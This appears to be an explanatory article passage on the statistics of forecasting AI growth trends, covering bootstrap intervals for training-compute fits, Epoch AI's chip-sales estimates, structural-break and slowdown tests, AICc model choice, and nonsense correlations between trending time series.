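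Resampling by year works the same way, with all the models from 2021 or 2023 entering or leaving the sample together. This accounts for shocks that affect the whole industry, such as a late chip generation. If Nvidia's new chips reach everyone in the same year, resampling by year is probably the more important of the two methods for training compute.

Neither version works well with very few groups, and the ranges tend to be too narrow. Six draws from six years contain only about four different years on average, and a sample made up mostly of 2022 and 2023 can give an absurd slope. Drawing years at random also assumes that one year's shock doesn't carry into the next, which rules out a random walk.

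With so little data, two simpler checks are worth adding. A forecaster can leave out each company and each year in turn, refit the line, and report how much the growth rate changes. A forecaster can also reduce the data to one figure a year, such as the largest run, and treat the series as a random walk. With six yearly growth rates averaging 5x and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the standard error is 0.5/√6, or 0.20, and the 90% interval is 3.3x to 7.5x. This is close to the interval from the clustering example. Both calculations use assumed inputs, but a range of about 3.5x to 7x seems easier to defend than 4x to 6x.

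Resampling can also account for errors in the compute estimates. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples each model's estimate and refits the trend in each round. For training compute, a forecaster could redraw each figure within Epoch AI's accuracy label (a factor of 3, 10 or 30) before fitting the line. This would widen the range, but it wouldn't solve the clustering problem unless the forecaster also drew the models in groups.

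### What the fits show

Epoch AI has fitted many trends to different parts of its database. The table lists the main ones.

| Models | Period | Number of models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | not given | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | not given | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
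| Frontier models (top 10), without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | not given | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | not given | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's main GPT models | up to May 2024 | 5 | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |
| Top 5 language models, 2025 analysis | from 2020 | 42 | 4.8x | 4.1x to 5.6x |
| Top 5 language models, if every run lasted one year | from 2020 | 19 | 3.2x | 2.3x to 4.3x |
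| Top 5 language models, current headline figure | from 2020 | not given | 5x | 4x to 6x |

Notable models include those that are widely cited, are widely used, or have set benchmark records. For the top 10 language models, Epoch AI labels the interval as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

The first two rows show how much the width of the interval depends on the time span. Epoch AI tripled its number of compute estimates between 2022 and 2024, yet the interval for the 27 months from February 2022 is 1.5x to 11.8x, compared with 3.7x to 4.6x for the whole period since 2010.

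An even shorter span gives almost no information. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that the median training compute of notable models grew 48x from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. It then compares the 1.35x with other growth rates. The average is 8x a year. With only two growth rates this far apart, a 90% interval for the average yearly growth factor would run from 0.0001 to several hundred thousand, so neither 1.35x nor 8x is much use as a forecast.

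The definition of a frontier model can change the growth estimate by more than the bootstrap interval suggests. Epoch AI used to define frontier models as those well above the average for their time. On the same data, that definition gives 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) instead of 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x), and the two intervals don't overlap. The size of the top group matters much less, as growth stays between 5.15x and 5.44x for any group from the top 5 to the top 20. But those groups share the same years and companies, so this narrow range is a poor measure of how uncertain the growth rate is.

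AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing systems that DeepMind released in 2017, used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves them out of its preferred estimate of 4.2x for the period after 2018. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x). The two systems came from one project in one year, so they should probably count as one observation.

One way to judge the intervals is a hindcast, a forecast that uses only the data available at a past date. Epoch AI refitted its trends using models released before OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in May 2020. It found growth of 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x) and 3.2x for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x). By Epoch AI's estimates, training used 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Training compute therefore grew 4.5x a year from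 GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Both rates are above the interval for notable models and below the interval for frontier models.

Epoch AI combines the two fits into a range of 3x to 7x, which contains the outcome. That is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but the range comes from comparing two definitions and is wider than either bootstrap interval. A confidence interval for past growth also doesn't have to contain the growth of the next three years.

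### When two fitted lines cross

The 3.2x figure comes from an analysis of how long training runs can get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses the 42 language models behind the 4.8x trend, 19 of which had known training times. For each of those 19, Epoch AI divided the model's compute by its training time to get the speed of the hardware, then multiplied by one year to get the compute the same machines would have delivered in a year-long run.

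A line through these values grows 3.2x per year, more slowly than the 4.8x of actual training compute, because it leaves out the effect of longer runs. The gap between the two lines shrinks by a factor of 1.5 (4.8/3.2) each year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will meet in March 2029. A model on the 4.8x trend would then need a full year of training. A model on that trend two years later would need 2.25 years (1.5²), which Epoch AI considers unlikely under current conditions because developers don't want to wait that long.

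Anyone who extends the 4.8x line past the crossing is therefore assuming that hardware will grow faster than it has, or that developers will accept runs of more than a year. If neither happens, growth falls to the hardware rate of 3.2x a year, and training compute would rise 10-fold between 2029 and 2031 instead of 23-fold. This slowdown can't be predicted from the fit of the 4.8x line, which has an R² of 0.91. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, and a line can fit past data very well while one of the causes of the growth is running out.

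Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41x as fast, developers used 1.69x as many, and runs lasted 1.53x as long. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth on a log scale. Faster chips and larger numbers of them together give growth of 2.4x a year, which is lower than the 3.2x estimate but inside its interval. If 2.4x is closer to the truth, growth after the crossing would be even slower.

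The date of the crossing is much less certain than either slope, because it depends on the small difference between them. If errors in the two slopes were independent, the gap could be shrinking by a factor of 1.06 to 2.1 a year, and the lines would meet between two and 27 years after mid-2025. The true uncertainty is smaller, because the 19 models are in both fits and the errors are therefore partly shared. Epoch AI's bootstrap gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030, but the summary on the same page gives 2026 to 2036.

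In a newer analysis, Epoch AI fitted the length of training runs directly and found that it grew 1.4x a year (1.3x to 1.5x) among 38 models. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. On these assumptions, runs reach that limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

A recent large run suggests a date near the end of that interval. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 90 to 120 days. If run length grows 1.4x a year from the middle of that range, it would reach 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit, in about 2029. This is weak evidence about the industry trend because it rests on one run.

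### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known estimate of training-compute growth, reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period. Doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x.

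The chart shows 15 systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure, an error that matters little against a 300,000-fold increase.

The bigger weakness was that the data spanned just over five years and ended with two DeepMind game-playing systems. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, growth between the first and last values would have been about 7x a year instead of 11x.

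OpenAI wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. But it thought the trend could continue for several more years, and that confidence that it would stop soon would be a mistake. Carey (2018), in a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, argued that training runs growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

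OpenAI's own cost figures support him. The company estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each. If chips had not become cheaper, a single training run would have needed the world's annual hardware budget by 2023, and cheaper chips would have delayed this by only about a year.

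Longer records gave lower estimates of growth. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 and found that training compute doubled about every two years in that period, so the 3.4-month doubling time applied to one unusual period. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated from 98 models released from 2010 onwards that training compute grew 4.4x a year (95% interval 3.8x to 5.3x), which means it doubled every 5.6 months. Its 2024 update found that growth in compute for frontier models had slowed around 2018.

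Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments used little of the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. If that is right, OpenAI's data covered a period of catching up, and adding more models from the same five years wouldn't have helped forecast later growth.

The trend soon failed. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A 3.4-month doubling time would have multiplied that by about 550 by May 2020, but GPT-3, then the largest language model, used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

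By July 2025 the 2018 trend line reaches 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP, nearly 50,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. By September 2026 it reaches 4 × 10^32. Infobae reports that OpenAI used 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. If these were Blackwell chips with 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, and OpenAI got a third of that peak, the run used roughly 7 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Matching the trend line in the same time would have taken more than 50 billion chips, over 2,000 times the number of AI chips in the world's data centres.

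Extrapolations that use more recent growth rates are off by much less. Extending 5x a year from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the estimate for Astra, and 4x a year gives 1.9 × 10^27. Part of the gap probably comes from GPT-3 being unusually large for its date, so any line that starts from it is too high. Astra's compute is also a rough guess, and other developers may have trained something larger without disclosing it.

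## Estimating growth in chip production and testing whether it has changed

Estimates of growth in chip production also depend heavily on the years they cover. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that sales had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. In October, it estimated growth of 2.5x a year since 2024, a period that excludes the growth of roughly 6x in 2023. Over four years, sales would grow 119-fold at the first rate and 39-fold at the second, a threefold difference. To judge whether growth has slowed, a forecaster needs to know how uncertain each rate is.

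### Fitting a line to five yearly values

The usual method is log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the values. It assumes the fixed-trend model. The fitted slope, b, is the log growth rate:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the year, y is the logarithm of that year's value, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. The table shows the calculation for five invented years of sales. A residual is the distance of a point from the line.

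| Year | Sales | Logarithm | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4.50 | 4.61 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 311 | 5.74 | 5.52 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 625 | 6.44 | 6.44 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1,255 | 7.13 | 7.35 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 4,358 | 8.38 | 8.27 | 0.11 |

The slope is 0.916, or growth of 2.5x a year. Its standard error depends on the scatter of the points, s, and on how far the years spread:

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

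standard error of b = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

The divisor is n − 2 because fitting the line estimates two quantities from the n values, its level and its slope. In the example, s is √(0.119/3), or 0.2. For five consecutive years Σ(t − t̄)² is 10, so the standard error is 0.2/√10, or 0.063.

A 95% range for the slope is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiplier is 1.96 in a large sample, but Student's t distribution gives 3.18 for n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, because so few data points give only an imprecise estimate of the scatter. An estimate of 0.2 is compatible with a true scatter anywhere from 0.11 to 0.75.

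The range for the log growth rate is therefore 0.715 to 1.118, or 2.0x to 3.1x a year. Over five years, this compounds to between 36x and 267x, with a central estimate of 98x. Using the normal critical value of 1.96 by mistake would give a range of about 50x to 180x.

Ten yearly values with the same growth and scatter give a much narrower range. Σ(t − t̄)² equals n(n² − 1)/12, which rises from 10 to 82.5, and the multiplier falls to 2.31. Growth is then between 2.4x and 2.6x a year, or 76x to 126x over five years. The top of the five-year range is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with 7.5 times for five values.

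These results assume the fixed-trend model. If the deviations from the trend were instead the shocks of a random walk, the estimated growth from five values would range from 1.8x to 3.4x a year.

### What the two estimates measured

Epoch AI calculated the 90% interval for its 3.3x figure, 2.7x to 4.1x, from the standard error of the slope, as in the example. Its headline referred to "total available computing capacity", which is a stock, but the fitted line describes quarterly sales, as does the October figure.

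Epoch AI published a table of chip sales with the January estimate, which makes it possible to check the fit. Adding up all the chips gives these totals, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 (incomplete) | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | 1,547 (incomplete) |

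Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, which agrees with the "roughly 6x" that Epoch AI reported in October. The 5.9x figure is slightly too high because the data for the 2022 quarter are missing a month of Google's chips. Filling in that month at the same rate lowers growth to 5.5x.

A line fitted to the 14 complete quarters, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third of 2025, gives growth of 3.9x a year (90% interval 3.5x to 4.3x), which is higher than the 3.3x Epoch AI published. The difference is probably due to incomplete data for the fourth quarter of 2025, the last in the table. Nvidia's figures for that quarter stop on 26 October, those from Google's supplier Broadcom stop on 2 November, and AMD's are missing, so recorded sales are 60% lower than in the previous quarter. Including that quarter lowers the estimate to 3.4x (2.8x to 4.0x), very close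 to the published figure.

A second problem, which raises the estimated growth rate, is that the table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI puts their share of production at that time at under 10%, but in its table they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. They account for only 9% of all the computing power sold since the start of 2022, but that total leaves out whatever they sold before 2024.

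Total sales therefore appear to jump 73% in the first quarter of 2024, while Nvidia's and Google's rose 30%. Between the full years 2023 and 2024, the total grew 4.1x, and sales by Nvidia and Google grew 3.1x. True growth was probably between the two, since AMD, Amazon and Huawei must have sold some chips in 2023.

Fitting a line to the seven complete quarters from the start of 2024 in the January data gives growth of 2.7x a year. Most of the gap between the January and October estimates was therefore already present in the January data. The quarters added since then and any revisions to older ones account only for the drop from 2.7x to about 2.5x.

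### Choosing which years to include

The table shows how the estimate changes with the starting date. Every fit ends with the third quarter of 2025 and uses only complete quarters.

| First quarter used | Number of quarters | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 14 | 3.9x | 3.5x to 4.3x |
| Q2 2023 | 10 | 3.3x | 3.0x to 3.7x |
| Q1 2024 | 7 | 2.7x | 2.5x to 3.0x |
| Q4 2024 | 4 | 2.5x | 1.7x to 3.6x |

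The first and third intervals don't overlap, because each was calculated as if growth were constant within its own window. None of the intervals includes the uncertainty from choosing the window. They are also too narrow because the quarters are not independent. For example, Amazon's figure in the table is the same in all four quarters of 2024, and so is Huawei's.

The best argument for using only recent years is that the market has changed. In 2022 Nvidia was still selling mostly A100s, the generation before the H100, and few companies were buying chips to serve chatbots. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100. Growing 6x from 91,000 H100-equivalents a quarter is much easier than growing 6x from several million. Starting in 2024 also avoids the change in coverage, which is a good reason to prefer that window whatever growth rate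 it gives.

A longer record can help because chip sales move in cycles, and a short window may contain only part of one. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell chips. A short window overstates long-run growth if it starts before such a jump and ends just after it, and understates growth if it ends while buyers are waiting for the next generation of chips.

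An earlier Epoch AI estimate, made over a longer period, put growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at about 2.3x a year since 2019. It covers only one company and measures the stock of chips instead of sales, but it suggests that 2023 was the exception and that 2.5x is fairly normal. So 2.5x seems a better central figure than 3.3x for a forecast of several years. But discarding 2023 altogether would remove the only evidence in the table that growth can double for a year.

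It is best to choose the window of years for a reason unrelated to the resulting growth rate, and to also report the rates from other windows.

### Testing for a structural break

A standard test for a structural break, the Chow test, compares one line through the whole series with two separate lines, one for the quarters before a given date and one for those after it. Two lines always fit at least as well, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. The test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

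F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂)/2] / [SSR₂/(n − 4)]

SSR₁ is the sum of squared residuals from fitting one line, and SSR₂ is the sum from fitting two. For the 14 complete quarters with a break at the start of 2024, SSR₁ is 0.563 and SSR₂ is 0.290, so F is 4.7. This exceeds the 5% significance threshold of 4.1. The p-value is 0.036, which is the probability of an F at least this large if there were no break. Growth is 4.4x a year before the break and 2.7x after it.

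However, the result depends on the change in coverage. Repeating the test with only Nvidia's and Google's chips gives an F of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant. Growth still falls, from 4.4x to 2.9x, but the jump from adding three companies no longer improves the two-line model's fit.

The choice of date is just as important. A forecaster who sees a bend in a chart in early 2024 and then tests for a break there has used the data to choose the date, but the threshold of 4.1 applies only to a date chosen in advance. The table shows the results for six possible dates, with all companies included.

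| Second line starts | Growth before | Growth after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 2.0x | 3.3x | 12.8 |
| Q3 2023 | 3.2x | 3.1x | 6.3 |
| Q4 2023 | 4.1x | 3.0x | 3.9 |
| Q1 2024 | 4.4x | 2.7x | 4.7 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.8x | 2.8x | 3.6 |
| Q3 2024 | 4.7x | 2.8x | 3.6 |

The strongest break is in the second quarter of 2023, when growth speeds up. Sales of H100s and H200s rose from 57,000 in the first quarter of that year to 151,000 in the second. The test detects a jump in level as well as a change in slope, so starting the second line one quarter later also gives a significant result, even though growth is then almost the same on both sides of the break.

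Nine independent tests at the 5% level, one for each possible break date, would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out corrected thresholds for a search over many dates. In a long series, searching the middle 70% of the data raises the threshold for this test from 3.0 to about 5.9.

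By that standard the 2023 break is significant and the 2024 break is not. The corrected thresholds are only a guide here because they assume a long series with independent errors. The 2023 break hardly needs a test, because its cause is known.

### Testing whether growth is slowing steadily

Growth may also change gradually, without a break on any particular date. Adding a squared term to the line allows for this:

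y = a + b·t + c·t²

The log growth rate is then b + 2c·t, so a negative c means growth is slowing. In the fit to the 14 complete quarters, the growth rate falls from 5.6x a year in mid-2022 to 2.7x in the third quarter of 2025. The log growth rate drops by 0.22 a year, with a 95% range from a drop of 0.48 to a rise of 0.04. The range includes zero, so the slowdown isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09).

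Forecasting with a squared term is risky. On the extended curve, growth would reach zero in early 2030 and sales would then shrink ever faster, merely because every parabola has a turning point.

For the seven quarters from 2024 onwards, the estimate is a drop of 0.04 a year, with a range from a drop of 0.75 to a rise of 0.68. The growth factor could therefore be halving every year, doubling every year, or anything in between. This result is not significant either, but the range is too wide to conclude that growth is steady.

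In October, Epoch AI said that some evidence pointed to a further slowdown since 2024 but that it was "not statistically significant". Ten quarters of data were probably available by then. If quarterly sales scatter around the trend by 0.1 on the log scale, the log growth rate has to change by about 0.33 a year for a test on ten quarters to have about a 50% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. A slowdown from 2.5x to 1.8x within a year is that large.

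Growth may have slowed even if the test finds no significant change. The confidence interval for the change in growth is more useful than the test result because it shows how large a slowdown the data can't rule out.

Epoch AI also cautions that the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

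Rough arithmetic suggests that a gap between chip generations could look like a slowdown in growth. Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by computing power per dollar, and computing power per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. If computing power sold grows 2.5x a year, spending grows about 1.7x. If spending kept growing at that rate, computing power sold would grow 1.7x in a year when new chips are no better value than old ones, and 3.4x in a year when a new generation doubles computing power per dollar. The drop from 2.5x to 1.7x is about as large as the smallest slowdown that ten quarters of data can detect.

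The two explanations lead to different forecasts because growth should recover from a lull once buyers switch to the new chips, but not from a lasting slowdown. A first sign comes from Google's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only 65%, and a move to more powerful models accounts for the rest.

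If the whole industry sold about 7.6 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter, 2.5 times the 2025 figure, the extra million would add 13% to industry sales in three months, while growth of 2.5x a year requires 26% a quarter. That fits the lull explanation quite well, though it is based on one supplier in one quarter.

### Why simple models win on short series

Forecasters often choose between a line, a curve and a broken line with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A common one for small samples is AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion:

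AICc = n·ln(SSR/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The model with the lowest value is preferred. The number of estimated quantities, k, includes the scatter, so it is 3 for a line and 4 for a curve. The last term is the small-sample correction, which grows very quickly as n approaches k + 1. The table shows the total penalty for each model and how much the curve must reduce the SSR to be preferred.

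| Number of values | Penalty for a line | Penalty for a curve | Reduction in SSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.0 | undefined | impossible |
| 6 | 18.0 | 48.0 | 99% |
| 8 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 69% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 45% |
| 14 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 25% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15% |

With five yearly values, AICc can't be calculated for a curve. With six, a curve has a lower AICc than a line only if it removes nearly all of the scatter that the line leaves. Rob Hyndman, a statistician and co-author of the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, notes that AICc tends to pick very simple models for short series. Each extra parameter adds estimation error, which usually makes forecasts worse when there are few values.

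AICc's penalty for extra parameters can be large enough to select a model with no growth for a series that is clearly growing. Suppose five yearly values grow 1.5x a year with a scatter of 0.2. The slope is 6.4 times its standard error, which is significant at the 1% level, yet AICc is lower for a model with no trend (4.8) than for the line (11.4). Choosing the model by AICc alone would mean forecasting no growth for a series that had grown fivefold in four years.

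For the 14 quarters of chip sales, the curve's SSR is 24% lower than the line's, just short of the 25% reduction needed to match the line's AICc. AICc is −36.6 for the line, −36.4 for the curve and −36.8 for two lines that break at the start of 2024. Analysts usually treat differences of less than about 2 as a tie.

However, the forecasts of sales growth over the next four years differ widely: 235-fold on the single line, 55-fold on the later of the two lines and 10-fold on the curve. The criterion can't distinguish between the three models on past data, so forecasters have to choose between them using knowledge of the industry, such as how fast chip makers can expand and how much buyers can spend.

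### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

The installed stock is a smoother series than sales, so fitting a trend to it gives a more confident answer from the same information. The stock is the sum of all past sales, so a weak quarter slows its growth only a little. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly growth in sales varied between 12% and 43%, while growth in the stock, calculated from the same table, stayed between 31% and 45%.

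| Fit to the seven quarters from Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval | Scatter (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in the quarter | 2.7x | 2.5x to 3.0x | 0.066 |
| Total sold up to the end of the quarter | 3.5x | 3.3x to 3.7x | 0.036 |

The fit to the stock adds no evidence, even though it has about half the scatter and an R² of 0.998. Consecutive values of the stock consist mostly of the same chips, so their errors are far from independent and the standard error formula gives a range that is much too narrow. The 3.5x rate also can't last unless sales growth speeds up, because a young stock's growth rate settles towards that of sales.

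The stock is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 3.5x over the previous year in the January table. If we set the mid-2024 stock to 1, it was 3.5 in mid-2025 and 9.1 in mid-2026. Companies therefore added 2.5 in the first year and 5.6 in the second, so sales grew about 2.2x. This is a little below the average of 2.5x since 2024 and consistent with some slowing. The estimate is rough because the two stock growth figures come from different releases, and Epoch AI may have revised the earlier sales in between.

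The growth rate also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure peak 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI has a second index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. By that measure, the stock grew 4.6x in the same year.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the analysis, says total AI chip capacity grew 4.6x in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x, and that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 provided 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Since sales are growing more slowly than the stock, the 4.6x rate will come down even if sales keep growing 3.3x a year. Sales growth may also slow. On Epoch AI's index, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chip has 8 times the capacity of an H200, but a Rubin chip has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

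## Testing whether two trends are related

Two growing series nearly always have a high correlation, even if they are unrelated. This matters because forecasters often turn a forecast of chip sales into a forecast of electricity use, and may justify that step by saying that compute and electricity are "95% correlated" or that both are rising. For example, *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $5 billion to $35 billion and describes a parallel jump in power demand.

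### What a correlation of 0.95 is worth

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the logarithms of the two quantities in the same year. If every point lies on a rising line, r is 1, and if the points show no linear pattern, r is near 0. "95% correlated" usually means that r is 0.95, in which case the line accounts for r², or about 90%, of the variation in electricity use. The phrase doesn't mean that compute accounts for 95% of electricity use.

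Because r can't go above 1, errors in a high correlation are lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes them nearly symmetrical, and it gives a 95% interval in three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For r = 0.95, z is 1.83.
2. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of z. The standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. With six pairs it is 0.58, so z runs from 0.70 to 2.96.
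3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.60 to 0.995.

| Pairs of yearly values | 95% interval when r = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.13 to 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.42 to 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.60 to 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.88 to 0.98 |

With six pairs, the interval is wide but well above zero, and the usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.004. These results are weaker evidence of a relationship than they appear, because both assume that each year's pair is an independent draw, which is not true of quantities that grow every year.

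### Why unrelated series correlate

Suppose two quantities with no connection each grow 65% a year, with independent random deviations of about 20% from their trends. The correlation between their logarithms will be roughly:

r ≈ g²V / (g²V + s²)

The log growth rate g is 0.50 and the typical deviation s is 0.20. V, the average squared distance of the years from the middle of the period, is (n² − 1)/12, or 2.92 for six years. The trend contributes 0.73 to the variance of each series and the deviations contribute 0.04, so r is about 0.95. That is as high as the correlation in the original claim, although neither series affects the other.

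More years of data make this problem worse. Over ten years, the same two series would correlate at about 0.98, because the trend's share of the variance grows while the deviations stay the same size.

Two unrelated series that both follow trends can correlate strongly even if they grow at different rates. Their correlation is roughly the product of each one's correlation with the calendar year. The Energy Institute's figures for world data-centre electricity use from 2020 to 2025 have a correlation of 0.99 with the calendar year, so they will correlate strongly with anything that has grown steadily since 2020.

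### Nonsense correlations

The statistician George Udny Yule named this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. The standard formula implied that the odds against such a result by chance were many millions to one.

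Yule thought the correlation was a fluke and rejected the idea that some common cause, such as the progress of science, must explain it. He thought the standard error formula was wrong because it assumed that each year's value was independent of the previous one. A small correction wouldn't help, since the correlation would still be significant even if the standard error were doubled.

To show how badly the formula could fail, he took two identical sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is zero. Over a very short part of the cycle, both curves are almost straight lines, so the correlation is close to +1 if they are moving in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. In randomly chosen short segments, values near +1 and −1 are the most common, and values near the true figure of zero are the rarest. A forecaster with six years of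 data from an investment boom may be looking at a segment like this.

Yule expected the correlation between marriages and deaths to disappear if the data covered a much longer period. This happens with the sine waves he used, but not with random walks.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and tested whether the two were related. At the 5% level, their test found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs, while a valid test would find one in 5 out of 100. The average test statistic was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, so they calculated that the significance threshold should be 11.2 instead of 2. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship 96% of the time.

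According to Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, Peter Phillips worked out the limiting distributions behind these results in 1986. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner found the exact spread of the correlation only in 2017. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, they proved that the variance of r approaches 0.2405 for long independent random walks, which is a standard deviation of 0.49. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 pairs of independent observations, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

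A longer record doesn't help because a random walk has no natural timescale. If we plot 100 steps and 10,000 steps at the same size, both charts show the same kind of long drifts up and down. A correlation doesn't depend on the units of either axis, so the correlation between two random walks has the same distribution at either length.

These results are for random walks without drift. Chip sales and electricity use drift strongly upwards, which makes the problem worse. The drift adds up faster than the shocks, so as the record gets longer, two unrelated random walks that both drift upwards look more and more like straight lines, and their correlation approaches 1.

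### Rank and distance correlations

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are alternatives to Pearson's r. Spearman's rho correlates the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, and Kendall's tau counts how often the two series move in the same direction between pairs of dates. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that both fail in the same way as Pearson's r. As independent walks get longer, the variance approaches 0.222 for Spearman's rho and 0.108 for Kendall's tau instead of zero. In their simulations with 2,000 values, the standard tests found a relationship between independent walks about 94% of the time.

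Kendall's test is no safer than Spearman's despite its smaller variance, because Kendall values are normally smaller and the threshold is lower to match. According to the paper, thresholds of about 0.81 for Spearman and 0.60 for Kendall would work for random walks without drift, however long the record.

Rank correlations are even less useful than Pearson's r for short growing series. Any two quantities that rise every year for six years have Spearman and Kendall correlations of exactly 1. If the six pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 720, so the test gives a highly significant result for any two series that rise every year.

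Distance correlation can detect curved relationships, and in theory it is zero only if two quantities are fully independent. But in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) found that it averaged about 0.5 between independent walks at every length from 50 to 5,000 values. Between the random steps that make up the walks, the average fell from 0.24 at 50 values to 0.025 at 5,000.

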